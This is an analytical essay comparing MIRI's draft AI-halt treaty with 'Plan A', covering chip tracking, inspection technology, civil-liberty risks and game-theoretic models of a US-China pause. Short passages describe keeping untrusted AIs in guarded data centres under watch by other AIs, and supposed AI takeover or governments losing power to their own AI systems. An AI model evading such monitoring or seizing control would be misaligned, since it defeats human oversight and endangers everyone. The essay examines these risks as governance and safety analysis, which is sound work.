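| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries |
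| How the council decides | By consensus | Usually by majority, with no vetoes |
| Power of other members | They can suggest changes | Each has one vote in a yearly conference that sets overall policy |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it | Can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days or ask for more time |
| Information about declared training | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
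| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Both council members must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Restricted AI research | Work that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or help people evade the limits | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and all AI research outside machine learning |

The rule on inspections could matter most. Under the book's draft, other countries could outvote China or the United States and send inspectors to a suspicious site. Under the later agreement, whichever of the two was under suspicion could veto the visit. A veto would look bad, and the rival's intelligence agencies would still be watching, but suspicion without proof could cause the agreement to collapse. The later agreement's two-member council would probably be easier to set up, because neither superpower would risk being outvoted on its own security.

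### Violations, outsiders and withdrawal

When one member complains about another, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Both drafts let any member take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The target can be another member or a country outside the agreement. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. Other members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

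This limits the use of force that Yudkowsky called for in 2023, but the attacker does not need the council's permission. The council reviews each action and can penalise a country that misuses the power. In MIRI's version, the consensus requirement would apparently let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could have both under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

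A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first disable or hand over its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other countries can still take protective actions against it. A superpower might refuse to give up its chips. Scher and his co-authors suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, but they do not require this.

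The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and a cautious project under global monitoring is ready to build it. They admit the agreement might not last that long. Leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

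### A path to adoption

Scher and colleagues sketch a path by which governments would reach such an agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would also start tracking chips and studying how to check compliance. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate binding limits, test the inspections and bring in other countries. The hotline with China that Amodei welcomed would be an early step on this path.

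The early steps would be easier to agree on, but they would leave developers free to train stronger models. Chips would also keep spreading, and better methods might make the planned limits too loose before they took effect. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start on a date for the binding limits.

### How Plan A would pace development

Plan A is a detailed story about the years up to 2040, in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries follow their own interests. In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but a deal delays it by ten years. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen described the aim as spreading the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

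| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What developers may train | New models up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with few exceptions | Models below a shared ceiling on capability, which rises over time |
| Who decides | The United States and China together | National regulators, with disputes settled by bargaining between governments |
| What safety researchers can study | Existing models, new models below the cap and approved exceptions | Ever more capable models, up to the level of the best human experts |
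| How it is meant to end | When alignment research meets a high standard, perhaps after decades | When people hand some powers to aligned AI, perhaps around 2040 |

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the story, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training better models there, and the two governments would jointly raise the limit on the models' capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AI was as capable as the best human experts and have millions or even billions of these AIs work on alignment.

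Developers would not need to trust these AIs. They would keep them in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and alert people. Once people were very certain they had solved alignment, they would give AI control over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader could use them in a coup. Human governments would still make everyday policy. In the story, superintelligence follows soon after, but Alexander says people could wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

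According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing, without a single global regulator. Developers would also have to publish their training methods and alignment techniques. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main mechanism for deciding the rules, because experts and governments everywhere could see a dangerous method and argue for a ban.

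Alexander gives several reasons to set a target date instead of halting for as long as it takes, mainly that treaties break down. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors would also miss some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the rest might gain a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade.

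### Is a halt easier to enforce?

Supporters of a halt argue that it is easier to define and enforce than Plan A. Under a halt, inspectors mainly have to check whether anyone is training a model above the cap, while Plan A also requires someone to judge whether each advance is safe. In the story, for example, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it because tests before release would no longer show what the AI could later do, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

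*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A on the grounds that countries sign agreements precisely to avoid settling disputes by brute force. Under Plan A, each superpower could destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began. The critic doubts that either would accept this without first knowing how they would settle disagreements. One of Plan A's authors replied that the loose arrangement would still be better than today's race, and invited people to suggest a better one. MIRI's agreement at least has a clear default, since training above 10²² FLOP cannot go ahead if the United States and China disagree about it.

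The threat to destroy chips is also less stable than nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch but no instrument can detect that an AI project has become dangerous. A government might destroy everyone's new chips by mistake, or deliberately because its own economy depended on them less.

Supporters of Plan A answer that a halt would slow safety research, because researchers would have only old or small models and couldn't find faults that appear only in stronger ones. MIRI's agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but someone would have to decide whether each stronger model was safe to train. If the technical body approved one such model after another, the halt would become a version of Plan A with stricter rules. Scher and colleagues accept slower research because, like Yudkowsky, they think relying on advanced AI to solve alignment would be an irresponsible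 gamble.

During a halt, a secret project could slowly overtake everyone else. Under Plan A the legal projects keep improving, so a project using smuggled chips would struggle to keep up, as Rodriguez and Cox point out. But a secret project could also copy the methods that Plan A makes companies publish, and Plan A acknowledges in its own story that the Chinese discovery would greatly help such projects.

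Plan A tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, but does not go as far as the research ban in MIRI's agreement. One reader of the plan shared Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about better algorithms and wanted governments to punish researchers who spread them. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

If the agreement under Plan A collapsed, countries could race using the far larger stock of chips they would have built by then. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to somebody who already thinks extinction is 99% likely, but a great deal to somebody who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion of AI progress. Plan A therefore depends heavily on the threat to destroy the new chips, more than a halt that limited chip production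 would.

Plan A includes a shutdown, called Plan S, among its alternatives without rejecting it, and one of its authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Another supporter of slowing down would rather let methods improve but tightly restrict the supply of chips, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

### Can a treaty bind a determined state?

Some critics think no treaty can stop a government determined to break it. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, later withdrew, and tested a bomb in 2006. International sanctions did not stop its programme. Defenders of treaties reply that the test came 21 years after North Korea joined, even though its government badly wanted a bomb. Nobody can be sure how much of that delay the treaty caused, but 21 more years without superintelligence would give alignment researchers much of the time Yudkowsky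 wants.

Both AI deals rely on control of the chip supply as well as a legal promise. As long as frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, most countries cannot build a frontier model if the United States and China control the supply. Chip controls would constrain the two superpowers much less, because they already have the chips and nobody could easily force them to comply. They would keep to an agreement only while their leaders feared superintelligence more than falling behind.

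The comparison with nuclear weapons is also limited because, if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a halt could not survive even one successful violation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the arrival of nuclear powers such as India, Pakistan and North Korea because none of them destroyed the world.

### Who would hold the power?

Ngo has not commented on these clauses, so the following is a reconstruction of how they might look to someone who shares his worry about concentrated power.

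MIRI's agreement would give two governments control over a technology that every country uses. They would receive information about all declared training, including other members', and only they could amend the agreement. Their officials could also read a developer's code and refuse permission to train. The agreement would treat unauthorised training as an attempt to build superintelligence, so prosecutors would not have to prove what an accused company intended, which would make its defence harder.

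The research rules could do similar harm, since officials would monitor where some scientists work. Under the book's draft, they would also track those scientists' whereabouts. Both drafts require penalties to be proportionate, but neither requires governments to let an independent court review a decision to ban a line of research.

The drafts contain safeguards, but these mostly help states detect cheating and protect states from each other, and do little for their own citizens. The Director-General serves at most two four-year terms, and the council can remove him or her earlier. Inspectors can make no more than 20 surprise visits to a country each year unless the council changes the limit, and MIRI's version bars them from taking data out of a training facility. People who report secret training can get asylum abroad, and their employers cannot hold them to confidentiality agreements.

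Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence and managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a good reason to prefer a halt to an uncontrolled race. They also suggest that governments could limit the new domestic powers through narrow laws, transparency and shared control with other countries, but the draft agreement would be more convincing if it made these protections conditions of membership.

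Plan A is closer to Ngo's sketch of AI governance. It keeps regulation national, has the two superpowers cooperate directly, and lets companies in several countries reach similar levels. Outsiders could see how frontier models are trained. But inspectors would have physical access to the data centres where most people's AI runs, so a government could read nearly everything its citizens asked an AI. The plan's critic says the strongest guarantees that companies delete users' data would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have weaker guarantees, and up to 100 billion, about 99.9% of the total at those limits, would have none.

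One commenter argued that governments able to carry out Plan A would prefer a version without the privacy rules, since each could gain power over its own citizens without threatening the other. A Plan A author replied that several governments, some of them democratic, would still be far less dangerous than a single world dictator. The author was also willing to allow much more private use and to drop the plan's ban on releasing advanced models for download, although that could help terrorists design pandemics.

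The commenter's worry also applies to a halt, though extending the whistleblower clause would help a little. The clause protects people who reveal hidden chips or forbidden research, but it does not clearly protect an official who reveals that a government is using chip inspections against its political opponents.

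## How could states check that others comply?

MIRI's agreement and Plan A would both fail if the United States or China could train a forbidden model without the other noticing. To verify compliance, governments would need to know where AI chips are, what they are computing, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research.

### Where are the chips?

The easiest time to start tracking a chip is when it is made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these factories could follow each chip through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Owners would need permission to resell a chip, and if a factory refused to cooperate, its production could be shut down under the agreement.

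Governments already do some of this checking. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the US government has required chipmakers since January to check who their customers are, as part of a policy of selling some chips to China. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes further checks that a government could introduce in about a year.

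Chips bought before a register existed are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

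Inspectors can visit declared sites and compare the chips there with the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that such visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them. A chip could also help show its location by answering a signal from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before the answer arrives limits how far away the chip can be. This gives only a rough location.

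To find undeclared sites, governments can look for heat and electricity use. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and few others that small have such equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, though four is a very small number. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images.

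Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use about the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily, and the power companies would have to share their records. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, among millions of other businesses that use a similar amount of power.

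### Could a large training run stay unseen?

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP over 120 days. That is a hundred times MIRI's proposed cap, and the size at which California's law begins to apply. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each H100, and with about 1.04 × 10⁷ seconds in 120 days, the number of chips it needs is

10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ × 1.04 × 10⁷) ≈ 19,300

The site would draw 19 MW at about one kilowatt per chip, and the chips would cost about $600 million at 2025 prices. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

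| Training run | H100s needed for 120 days | Power | Could the site stay unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 193,000 | 193 MW | Very difficult, even if the owner tried to hide it |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 19,300 | 19 MW | Unlikely, unless the owner tried to hide it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,930 | 1.9 MW | Quite possibly, since it would resemble many commercial buildings |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 193 | 0.19 MW | Probably, unless chip records or an informant gave it away |

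Satellites would therefore probably find the 19 MW site if nobody tried to hide it. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They add that the evidence on concealment is thin.

The missing chips are a bigger problem than the limits of satellites. The run needs 19,300 chips, so a million missing chips would be enough for about fifty such runs at once. Governments would have to trace most of them when the agreement began, while purchase records were recent and former employees still remembered where the equipment went.

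Better training methods would make a cap on computation less effective over time, and would also allow a hidden site to be smaller. If efficiency tripled each year, training an equally capable model would take less than 10 MW after about seven months, and only about 2,100 H100s after two years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs less computation, searching for hidden sites will fail before monitoring factories or supervising known data centres does.

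### What are the chips doing?

Under MIRI's agreement, people could keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations.

One such tool measures the electricity that a chip uses. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a sensor on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip's power use in five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even though it had not seen those models before. The sensor shows what type of work a chip is doing without revealing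 the model's weights or its users' questions.

False alarms may be a serious problem in a full data centre. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) set three detection rules so that each would mistake ordinary inference for training 1% of the time. When requests for inference arrived in regular waves, all three rules misclassified it as training every time. Even at a 1% error rate, a data centre running only inference would set off about three false alarms a day if inspectors judged each five-minute period separately. Power readings are therefore better for deciding where to look more closely than for accusing a country of cheating.

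Inspectors could also read performance counters inside the chip, but this can greatly slow the chip's work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes an earlier method that identified types of inference with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. Faster methods exist, but a rival government would have to trust that the operator had not falsified the readings.

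Chips could produce the evidence. Some Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which can prove, without revealing the data used, that a particular program ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that if a regulator required it, companies could use this within two to three years to prove which model had produced an answer. Chips with the expiring licences that Aguirre suggests could also report how much computation a training run used. The main difficulty for international use is trust, since China might not believe a report from an American chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that cryptographic proof of how a model was trained still needs research and development.

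### How to check work without reading all of it

Naci Cankaya, a researcher on AI verification, has designed a system that does not require both sides to trust the same chip. The working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, would have inspectors check a data centre's work in five steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy all data entering or leaving the data centre's computers.
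2. The taps turn the data into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The foreign government receives only the hashes.
3. The data centre's owner keeps the original data and declares what each part was for.
4. The foreign government picks some hashes at random, and the owner puts the matching data into a sealed computer room.
5. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes and repeat the declared work. They send out only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work broke the rules.

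Random checks can work well even when they cover only a small share of the records. If a share *q* of the records shows forbidden work and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one such record is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If one record in a thousand shows forbidden work, checking 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that inspectors always recognise forbidden work. That risk might deter a government that badly wants to avoid exposure.

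*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that software can reproduce a language model's output exactly, even on a different Nvidia chip, if the checker knows enough about the original setup. This used to look difficult because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. With exact reproduction, inspectors would not need to accept a near match that might hide extra work.

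*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes similar taps to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of hidden work out of a data centre. Such taps would not directly prevent the work, and they cannot monitor a data centre where nobody has installed them. Guards would also have to protect the equipment from tampering.

A false alarm could cause a diplomatic crisis. If a fault affected one check in 100,000, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms daily. Cankaya therefore wants the two governments to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, and to test the system long enough to learn what normally causes mismatches.

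Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works in a large data centre. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo Design, reports that Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of H200s and that Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of the taps, Amodo rated seven of the 17 necessary engineering projects as "not on track" and six as "not started". Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* still concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

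### Is anyone doing forbidden research?

AI researchers leave evidence of what they are working on, including code, messages, experiment logs and requests for computing time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors access to nearly all of this at each other's leading companies. The inspectors would work beside employees, question them, and use AI to search the records. They could start with the experiments that used the most computing power and check whether they were meant to make AI more capable.

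This proposal needs no new technology, because the companies already keep most of the records. It could support rules that go beyond a simple compute cap, such as limits on how long AI agents may do research without a person checking their work. But inspectors at known companies would not see a secret laboratory elsewhere, so governments would still need to track chips.

Whistleblowers and spies could help find a secret laboratory. If each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when only 20 do. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in a dictatorship fear might keep them all quiet. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants without the other government's permission, but outsiders cannot judge how often they would succeed.

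Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on hardware. If a register covers 99% of the world's chips, a cheat can use at most the remaining 1%. Monitoring 99% of researchers doesn't limit cheating in the same way, because one person outside the system could make a discovery that everyone can use. Once people know a method, inspectors also can't remove it as they could illegal chips.

The purpose of research is also often unclear, whereas a chip either meets a technical definition or doesn't. An experiment that helps a model follow instructions might make it both safer and more capable. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. No test has measured how often inspectors would miss forbidden research or accuse innocent researchers. Of the eight sets of proposals that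 Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher co-wrote both.

As AI does more research, some of that research may become easier to monitor. Thousands of AI agents testing new methods need chips and produce logs, whereas an engineer can think about a method without leaving a record. Inspectors who controlled the chips could therefore limit automated research, though they could not stop people from developing ideas themselves.

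### What would inspectors learn?

The methods that protect secrets best are mostly the least ready, and the ones that governments could use soonest often reveal the most.

| Method | What it can detect | Cooperation needed | Readiness in 2026 | Legitimate secrets it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and factory monitoring | New chips that go missing | Chipmakers, owners and governments | Could start now, but tracing older chips will take longer | Who owns how many chips |
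| Satellites | Data centres above about 10 MW | None | In use, but the published test is small | Little beyond the size of a site |
| Electricity records | Large, steady users of power | Power companies | Records exist, but the detection rate is unknown | Businesses' electricity use |
| Inspectors who count chips | Undeclared chips at a known site | Access to the building | Could start now | The site's size and layout |
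| Power sensors on chips | Training on chips declared for inference | Permission to install sensors | Tested on single chips | The type of work and when it happens |
| Hardware that reports or limits its use | Where a chip is and how much it computes | Chipmakers and owners | Some features exist, but stronger ones need research | Only what the chip reports, if the design is secure |
| Network taps and repeated work | Work that differs from the declaration | Access to the site and stored data | Small pilots | Only agreed results, if the sealed room is secure |
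| Inspectors inside AI companies | Forbidden training and research | Access to nearly everything | Needs no new technology, but rival states have not tried it | Almost all research and internal messages |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and research | Legal protection, and perhaps asylum | Could start now, but the detection rate is unknown | Whatever the person discloses |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | None | In use, but its abilities are secret | Potentially anything |

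Several imperfect methods together can catch many more violations than one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, only about 1.6% would get past all six. In practice, some of the misses would be related. For example, a site missing from the chip register would also have no inspectors, sensors or taps.

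AI Frontiers argues that companies would lose little by admitting foreign inspectors, because governments can already steal their secrets easily. This may be true of some secrets, but stealing is slower and yields less than being allowed to read everything. If the agreement collapsed, each country would also resume the race knowing the other's best methods. Governments could begin with inspectors and replace some of them with taps and sensors as the technology improved.

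Armies and intelligence agencies may not want inspectors inside their data centres, so the commentary on Article VII of the draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows less intrusive monitoring of sensitive sites. This might persuade more governments to join, but it would also weaken checks in some of the places where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

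### How much power would monitoring give the state?

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip tracking with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not created a police state. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a register of such chips would mostly affect large companies. According to the post, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers.

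That comparison is convincing for chip registers but much less so for inspections of research. A register records that a company owns 50,000 chips, while an inspector who can read the company's messages might learn which employees belong to a union or dislike the president. Checks on what the chips are doing could also expose users' conversations with AI, unless the sealed rooms worked as planned.

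Rules on chips could also become more intrusive. Sastry and Heim (2024), who support using computing power to govern AI, warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and centralise power. The Astral Codex Ten post suggests taxing ordinary computers, or redesigning them so that they could not train AI, if production grew enough to make them a risk. That would affect ordinary buyers without requiring anyone to monitor them.

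Ngo has not assessed these methods, but his worry about concentrated power suggests asking who receives the information and how much inspectors collect. A foreign inspector who sees only whether a run broke the rules has little to use against anyone, but a domestic agency that keeps every researcher's messages could search them years later for something unrelated to AI. Legislators could reduce that danger by requiring the agency to delete records after a set time and barring police from using them in other cases.

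## Does rivalry between states make a pause ineffective?

Inspections are useful only if governments agree to hold back, and many people doubt that rivals will. An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vance said he didn't know, because he was unsure what China would do if America paused: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

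The objection is that if one country pauses, its rival will carry on, so dangerous AI will arrive almost as soon as it would have anyway. The pause would then leave the risk in place and give the lead to the country that cared too little about the danger to stop.

This is an argument against a selective pause, which binds some countries and leaves others free. MacAskill and Karnofsky were discussing such pauses when they worried about followers catching up. The argument doesn't apply to a joint pause that both countries keep, because neither would continue development. A critic of a joint pause has to argue that rivals would never agree to one, or that one of them would cheat. The Center for American Progress was hopeful before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, arguing that controlling AI requires time more than chips or money, and that the two countries could help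 create that time.

### The race as a game

Game theorists study choices like this by scoring each outcome. Using invented scores, suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The gap between 4 and 0 reflects what many people in both capitals seem to believe about winning and losing the race. An essay in Lawfare opposes the race but grants that winning might bring unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation in a war.

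With these scores, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust would not help, since each side would gain by racing even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

Now suppose that racing ends in disaster for everyone with probability *p*, whoever is doing it, and that disaster scores 0.

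| Outcome for the United States | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Racing alone now has an average payoff of 4(1 − *p*). Once *p* is above 1/4, that is less than 3, so a country does best by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but still does best by racing if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the countries end up in depends on what each expects of the other. AI Frontiers calls this the assurance dilemma, in which an agreement would benefit both sides but neither knows whether the other will keep its word.

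The model also gives the amount of trust required. If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back pays 3*r* and racing pays (1 − *p*)(1 + 3*r*). Holding back is the better choice when

*r* > (1 − *p*) ÷ 3*p*

If the risk of disaster were 30%, a government would need to be about 78% sure that its rival would pause before it could justify pausing too. The confidence required would fall to 33% at a 50% risk, and to less than 2% at a 95% risk.

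Inspections can help even a government that sees no risk of disaster. Suppose inspectors have a chance *v* of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to resume racing. A cheat caught in time gets 1 instead of 4, so the average payoff from cheating is 4 − 3*v*. This is less than the payoff of 3 from keeping to the pause if *v* is above 1/3.

These results assume that disaster is no worse than being left behind. A leader who would much rather lose the race than die might score extinction at −10. Racing alone then becomes worse than mutual restraint once the risk reaches about 7%, which is within the 1–10% range MacAskill once estimated for an AI takeover.

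Even then, holding back alone makes no sense if one racer is as dangerous as two, because it doesn't reduce the risk. It can make sense if competition makes rivals less careful. Suppose that two racers run a 30% risk of extinction and one running alone would run a 20% risk. If extinction is valued at −10, joining the race has an expected value of −2.3 and staying out has one of −2. So a selective pause can be worthwhile without the rival's cooperation, provided that it makes the rival less hasty. It is hard to know whether China would slow down if no rival were chasing it or ahead of it.

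### Whose beliefs about the risk count?

The *p* in the model is each government's own estimate of the risk, which may be far from the truth. If Washington puts the risk at 50% and Beijing puts it at 10%, on the original scores Beijing races whatever Washington does. Washington can see this, so it races too, despite its higher estimate. The agreement therefore fails if either government is sceptical of the risk, or if either wrongly thinks the other is.

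Evidence of danger that both governments can examine would therefore help a pause more than evidence that convinces only one of them. Speeches are weaker evidence that a government is afraid, because a country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down, and so has a reason to sound worried. A government could show that its fear was real by making a sacrifice, such as stopping its own largest training runs or letting foreign inspectors in.

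At Yudkowsky's odds, a government hardly needs to trust its rival. If it were 95% sure of disaster, it should hold back even if it thought its rival had only a 2% chance of holding back too, because racing would so rarely leave it better off. Yudkowsky thinks the obstacle is that leaders do not share his beliefs. A president who says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" is playing the first version of the game, in which the winner gets 4 and nobody dies.

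Yudkowsky's proposed threat to bomb a rogue data centre is meant for governments like that. It lowers the score for racing alone below 3, even for a leader who does not fear AI. The threat works only if the leader believes it, which is doubtful when the target is the United States or China.

Ngo's idea that AI threatens each state from within changes the game in a different way. Ngo has not modelled this, so what follows is a reconstruction. Suppose the danger falls on whichever country builds the AI, and that with probability *d* its government loses power to a domestic faction or to its own AI systems. Rulers may fear this more than being left behind, so this outcome scores −2 here. If the rival is racing, joining in now scores 1 − 3*d* on average, and staying out still scores 0. Once *d* is above one-third, a government does better by holding back whatever its rival does, without having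 to trust its rival.

That is a stronger result than a shared disaster can give, because a government can avoid a danger from its own AI by not building it, but this would not protect it from a rival's superintelligence. If Ngo is right about the danger and leaders came to see it, rivalry would be much less of an obstacle to a pause. But rulers may instead expect AI to secure their power at home, and by the same reasoning they would then race harder. In the disaster that Ngo described on Manifold, rival groups inside one country hand work to AI to beat each other. A government divided in this way might be unable to hold back even if it wanted to.

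### How long could the United States stop alone?

*Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) argues that American companies could pause for a month without losing the United States' lead, so the first stage of a slowdown would need an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not one with China.

Estimates of America's lead over China in late 2026 range from about three to seven months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. A reply to Mo Abu Baker implies six months: Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October with a score of 162 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which the American model GPT-5.5 Pro had first beaten on 23 April. In October, Epoch AI put models that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. All three estimates compare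 released models. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real lead may be longer.

The table measures progress in months at today's pace. It assumes that every American company stops completely, which is much more than Anthropic did when it delayed one training run.

| American lead at the start | Length of the American stop | Result if China keeps its present speed | Result if China drops to half speed once level |
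|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | US ahead by 2 months | US ahead by 2 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | China ahead by 3 months | China ahead by 1.5 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | China ahead by 9 months | China ahead by 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | US ahead by 5 months | US ahead by 5 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | Level | Level |
| 6 months | 12 months | China ahead by 6 months | China ahead by 3 months |

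The last column accounts for Chinese companies having less to copy after an American stop. A follower can read the leader's papers, train on the outputs of the leader's models, and avoid ideas that the leader has already tried without success. None of this helps once the follower has caught up. China might therefore catch up on schedule and then find further progress much harder.

The gap in computing capacity gives this some support. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took 100 days in Tennessee would take almost four years at the Chinese site. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's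 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese models are months behind while Chinese computing is years behind, following must take much less computing than leading.

The comparison is between two sites, though, and a company can spread its work over several. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November. The half-speed figure is also a guess. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive even with far less computing power, and some of that inventiveness came from having to work with less.

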